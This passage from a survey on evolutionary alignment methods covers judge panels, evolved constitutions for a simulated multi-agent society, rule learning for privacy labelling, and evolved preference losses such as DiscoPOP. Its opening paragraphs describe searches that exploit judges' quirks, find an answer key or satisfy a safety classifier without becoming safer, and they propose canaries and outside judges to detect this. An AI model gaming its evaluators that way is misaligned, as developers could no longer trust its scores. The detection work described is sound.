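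A panel of automatic judges makes it harder for the search to exploit any one judge's quirks. Wahi cautions that different judges can still share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated searches against the same panel can expose it.

Testing the final model on new prompts with the same judge can show that the search memorised its training examples, but detecting an exploit that works on every prompt requires a different judge. EvoPref's final safety test used the same classifier that had supplied its fitness scores, so it couldn't show whether the adapters had become safer or had only learned to satisfy the classifier. Korotyshova and colleagues used a better check, with GPT-4o as an outside judge.

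Wahi also describes canaries, which are test items whose listed answer is deliberately wrong. A system that reasons normally should fail them, so a pass suggests that it has found the answer key. Canaries suit tasks with correct answers. For contested questions, developers could instead reserve a group of people from each side to judge only the finished model.

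## Can evolution search over rules or training losses instead of weights?

People can judge a finished model's answers, but they can't read its weights to find out why it gives them. Evolution can also search over things people can read. Li and colleagues evolved written personas in EvolutionaryAgent. Other researchers have evolved the rules a model follows, or the formula for the loss that gradient training minimises.

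### Why do written rules suit evolution?

A constitution is a list of written rules for a model's behaviour. Developers can train a model to follow the rules, or put them in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged.

Evolution can search over versions of a written constitution, because a language model can propose sensible edits and selection needs only a score for each version. Random mutation fails because most random changes to a sentence produce nonsense. Gradients are little help either. A gradient method could adjust the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but the result usually wouldn't correspond to readable words.

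A language model might change the instruction "do not take sides on disputed political questions" to "give each side one short paragraph" or "decline to discuss the question", and a panel could score the answers that each version produces. Someone who wants the model to report the evidence would see from reading the two versions that neither requires it. With an evolved adapter, they would have to test the model to find this out.

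Specific rules also leave less open to interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment that compared detailed constitutions with a single principle, roughly to do what is "good for humanity". The single principle worked fairly well, but detailed rules gave better control over particular behaviours. A model's interpretation of a vague principle depends on its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others.

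Searching over prompts can compete with gradient training on ordinary tasks. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model reads records of earlier attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and edits the prompt, drawing on a Pareto front of the best prompts so far. The resulting prompts outperformed GRPO training on 24,000 attempts.

### Constitutional Evolution

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) evolves rules for a small simulated society. Six agents, all run by the open model GPT-OSS-120B, spend 40 turns on a 6 × 6 grid. One team of three needs 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it and takes one action per turn, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking.

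Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least. Four of the six agents are gone by the end, and an agent can improve its chances of staying in by harming a rival.

The fitness of a constitution is its stability score,

$$S=\max(0,\;0.5P+0.3V-0.2C),$$

where $P$ is the average progress of the two projects, $V$ the share of agents still alive at the end, and $C$ the number of attacks and thefts, scaled to a maximum of 1. Since at most two agents can survive, the highest possible score is $0.5+0.3\times\frac{1}{3}=0.6$.

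The search started from a constitution that encouraged sabotage and hoarding. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved separately for 30 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B received a constitution with its scores and rewrote it, and two simulations tested each new version. Every five rounds, the best 20% of each population migrated to the next one, so better rules could reach a population that had stopped improving.

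The researchers compared the result with the starting constitution, with three vague principles (be helpful, harmless and honest) and with a constitution that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote in one attempt. The figures are averages over ten simulations. "Social actions" are messages and gifts.

| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Social actions | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% | 100% |
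| Vague principles | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% | 0% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% | 0% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. The top rule, "Deposit First", reads "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Another forbids attacking or stealing "unless directly attacked in the same turn". Under the vague principles, agents often took honesty as a reason to announce what they were doing instead of doing it. The evolved rules allow a public message only when an agent finds at least two needed resources on one square.

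The comparison with Claude gave evolution an advantage. Claude had one attempt and no feedback, while the search tested about 90 constitutions. Kumar and colleagues report that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they published leaves out the score formula. It also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, whereas they have unlimited capacity in the description of the simulation.

A fairer baseline would be to generate 90 constitutions independently with a model, test them all and keep the best. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search while generating far less text.

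The evidence for using three populations is also weak. Two runs with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530, and three runs with a single population reached 0.536, 0.364 and 0.255. The best single-population run did slightly better than the weaker three-population run.

The productivity figure doesn't fit the published rules. An agent gathers one unit per turn, and with an elimination every ten turns, the six agents have only 180 turns in total. They could gather at most 180 of the 300 units the projects need, yet productivity reached 91%. The simulation must have differed from its description. If all four constitutions ran in the same simulation, their ranking could still be right.

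### Did evolution resolve a disagreement?

The agents interpreted the vague principles differently. Being helpful could mean gathering, sharing or coordinating, and scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 across runs. With the evolved constitution, scores stayed between 0.55 and 0.57. Evolution removed the ambiguity by selecting the interpretation that scored best.

But the researchers had already decided what counted as best. They describe the survival term as a concern for the worst-off, yet the Overseer removes four agents whatever the constitution, so every constitution except the violent one got the same 0.1 from this term. The evolved and vague constitutions both had zero conflict, so their scores differ only in productivity. The researchers confirmed that their ranking holds under other weights, but the evolved constitution would beat the vague one with any positive weight on productivity.

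Someone who thought that a good society needs conversation, or that agents should refuse to compete for survival, would want a different score, and the search would then find different rules. The evolved rule against violence even ends with the reason that "minimizing conflict protects score", but readers can at least see this reasoning and object to it.

Kumar and colleagues did not test whether the rules transfer to other environments. Several wouldn't transfer as written, since they mention wood, gems and the Overseer's schedule. The advice to communicate less may also depend on the game. The agents all run the same model under the same rules, so they can predict each other's behaviour without talking, which people and their assistants usually can't do.

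For a contested principle, a developer could run a separate search for each panel. The panels that favour refusal, balance and evidence would each get a constitution of perhaps seven rules, and the same model could follow any of the three without changes to its weights. Users could read the rules before choosing, which is easier than interpreting an archived adapter's scores.

### Learning rules from labelled examples

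Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, learn rules from labels instead of simulations. Their main task is to mark private information in legal, medical and financial documents. Organisations define privacy differently, so the labels show what a particular organisation wants. The method repeats four steps:

1. A language model applies the current rules to eight documents.
2. A second call to the model examines the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
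3. Another call writes the new or revised rule if one is needed.
4. The model applies the changed rules to the same eight documents. The change stays if the score improves. Otherwise, the system tries again a few times before giving up.

MAC keeps only one constitution at a time, so it is closer to Rechenberg's contest between one parent and one offspring than to a population. One rule it learned for legal documents is to mark exact dates of personal events, such as "22 August 2003", but not vague references such as "on a day in June".

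The table compares MAC with GEPA and with MIPRO, another prompt optimiser, using a model with 14 billion parameters. The F1 score combines the share of marked phrases that are private with the share of private phrases that the model marked, and a perfect score is 100.

| Documents | GEPA | MIPRO | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 50.1 | 44.3 | 67.3 |
| Financial | 28.8 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Medical | 16.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 |

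MAC also won five of the six comparisons on smaller models, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Each test set has only 16 documents. In a further experiment on adding examples to the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 16 on medical documents without any added examples, below both rivals. Each method supposedly had 480 evaluations, but for MAC this seems to cover only step 1. Testing the changes in step 4 would at least double the number.

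Thareja and colleagues' results don't quite support their description of MAC as matching gradient training – or coming close to it – while leaving the weights unchanged. On legal documents with a 3-billion-parameter model, MAC scored 36.0, GRPO 39.7 and supervised fine-tuning 56.6. A version called MAC+ scored 59.0, but it changes weights by fine-tuning the models that write and apply the rules.

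MAC assumes that every phrase has one correct label. If staff at two hospitals disagree about whether a diagnosis is private and their labels are pooled, the choice of score determines whose view the rules follow. Marking one more type of phrase as private raises F1 whenever the share of its labels that are "private" is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 67.3, the threshold is about 34%, so a 40% minority that wants a type of phrase kept private would get its way. Running MAC separately on each hospital's labels would give two lists of rules that the staff could compare line by line.

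Labels also don't show why people chose them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model guesses principles that could explain preference labels and scores each guess by how well it predicts the whole dataset. With a 60/40 split, the majority's principle would score higher because it would predict more labels.

*Beyond Preferences* proposes instead to use people's written reasons for their preferences, along with general statements of their values. One annotator might prefer a refusal on carbon taxes out of concern about AI persuasion, and another because they found the balanced answer badly written. They would give the same label for reasons that support different rules. Participants could also propose principles and vote on them, as in Collective Constitutional AI. This gives people more direct control over the wording, although somebody still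 has to choose the participants and the voting rule.

### Letting evolution choose the loss

Rules in a prompt work only if the model follows them. A two-level method instead uses gradients to change the weights and an outer search to choose the loss. For each candidate loss, the developer trains a model and scores its behaviour, then uses the score to propose the next candidate. The outer search doesn't need to differentiate through the whole training run.

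*Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of search over training losses. GPT-4 wrote about 100 losses as computer code. Each replaced the DPO loss in training a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 graded the model's answers on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. GPT-4 received the scores of earlier losses before writing the next.

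The loss that the researchers singled out, DiscoPOP, uses the same quantity as DPO. With $z=\beta h$, where $h$ is the model's lean towards the preferred response, it is

$$f(z)=\left(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\right)\log(1+e^{-z})+\sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z},\qquad \tau=0.05.$$

The first part is the DPO loss, and the second is an exponential loss. As the model begins to favour the preferred response, the weight moves quickly from the DPO loss to the exponential loss.

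This switch creates a bump in the loss, which rises from about 0.79 at $z=-0.12$ to 0.85 at $z=0$ and 0.88 at $z=0.07$, then falls steadily. Training starts at $z=0$, so the slope initially pushes the model towards the rejected response. Lu and colleagues suggest that this unusual shape might help training, but when they set $\beta=0.01$, a model meant to write positive film reviews wrote mostly negative ones, probably because it was stuck on the wrong side of the bump.

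When labels conflict, the bump could determine whether the model favours the majority's answer or the minority's. Averaged over a 60/40 split, the loss has a local minimum on each side of zero. At $\beta=0.05$, the value used in the search, and with a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the majority's answer gets almost 100% probability at the deeper minimum and less than 1% at the shallower one. Following the gradient exactly from the reference model leads to the shallower minimum. Real training takes larger, noisier steps and shares parameters across prompts. This probably carries most pairs over the bump, since models trained with DiscoPOP did well on average.

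On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single answers, DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 was 13.2%, compared with 11.2% for DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. DPO was slightly ahead on summarisation, with 88.3% to DiscoPOP's 87.6%. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score in the search did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, an example of the usual selection error.

Later work applies the idea to reinforcement learning. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) evolved 63 variants of GRPO for maths, and the best raised the overall score from 47.9 to 52.5. Picking the top score out of 64 probably exaggerates the improvement.

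A short test may also favour losses that only help early in training. *AutoPref* (2026), which evolves preference losses for route-planning and similar problems, therefore tests each candidate on both an untrained model and a partly trained one.

### Losses evolved for unreliable labels

DiscoPOP's search used a single ordinary dataset. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) instead evolved losses to handle particular flaws in the data. Its method, Mirror Preference Optimization, represents parts of the loss as small neural networks and improves them with evolution strategies. Each generation has 256 versions of the loss, each used to train a separate agent.

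Training 256 language models per generation would be impractical, so the agents control a simulated four-legged robot. The robot can already walk and must learn from 1,280 preference pairs to walk without using one leg. The original robot earns a reward of 1,700 on this task, and a robot trained directly on the task earns 3,900. The noisy datasets have 10% or 30% of their labels reversed at random. In the mixed-quality dataset, each attempt in a pair could come from either robot, so some pairs compare two good attempts or two bad ones.

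When the researchers fixed part of the formula, the search repeatedly found losses close to

$$\mathcal{L}=-a\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-b\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\right).$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred response, and the second resembles DPO without a reference model. The search tuned $a$ and $b$ to the dataset. Letting the search change more of the formula led to better results. The table shows average rewards.

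| Loss | Clean labels | Mixed quality | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| Imitation only | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
| Evolved on mixed quality | 3,560 | 3,627 | 3,371 | 2,681 |
| Evolved on 30% reversed | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The loss evolved on the noisiest labels more than doubled DPO's reward on those labels. DPO makes its largest updates when a label contradicts the model, whereas the evolved loss then relies mainly on imitation, in effect treating the label as a probable mistake. It gives more weight to the comparison as the model comes to agree with the label.

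This is sensible for random errors but risky for contested signals. If everyone prefers balanced answers and 30% of labels are wrong, the labels look the same as if 30% of people preferred refusals. A loss that is good at ignoring the errors would therefore also ignore the minority. In the robot experiment, a true reward shows which labels are wrong, but there is no such reward in a dispute over neutrality.

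The evolved losses also transferred poorly to language models. Those close to the formula above performed about as well as an existing method, and the more flexible ones did badly. Alfano and colleagues then used what they had learned to design a new loss by hand, which starts with imitation and gradually shifts to comparisons. Its best version beat DPO in all three language model tests. With a Mistral model, for example, its win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6%, compared with 32.8% for DPO. After correcting for answer length, those win rates were 30.6% and 29.5%, and DPO won one of the three tests.

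The three schedules tried for the shift ranked in opposite orders on the robot and the language models. The schedule that did best in all three language model tests did worst on every robot dataset. Robot tests may lead to useful ideas, but they are a poor guide to which loss a developer should use.

### Evolving prompts while gradients train the weights

*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a method that changes a model's weights together with its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. In each round, the model answers the same problems under several system prompts. The method uses the rewards both to update the weights with gradients and to rank the prompts for evolution. A language model then edits the best prompt based on its successes and failures, and sometimes combines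 the strengths of several prompts.

The weights change every round, so a prompt's scores from different rounds aren't comparable. The method instead keeps a rating for each prompt, like a chess rating, based on which others it beat in the same round. If a panel's opinions changed over time, a developer could rate constitutions the same way, although old ratings would take time to adjust.

The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 45.1% to 38.8% on difficult maths problems, and by 48.6% to 44.2% on questions that required web searches. It also beat evolving the prompts alone. The search test had only 64 questions, so the gain there was about three questions. All the tasks had answers that a program could check, so the experiments provide no evidence about disagreements between people.

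Searching over rules or losses could make it easier for people to supply the fitness scores. A panel that judged 200 answers from each of 100 trained models would make 20,000 judgements, about a twentieth of the number of responses in an EvoPref run. Panels from different groups could also vote separately, and the developer could score a loss by the approval of the worst-served group.

As with group-robust DPO, protecting the worst-served group this way wouldn't let a single model satisfy groups that want opposite answers. The search would have to produce a separate model or constitution for each group.
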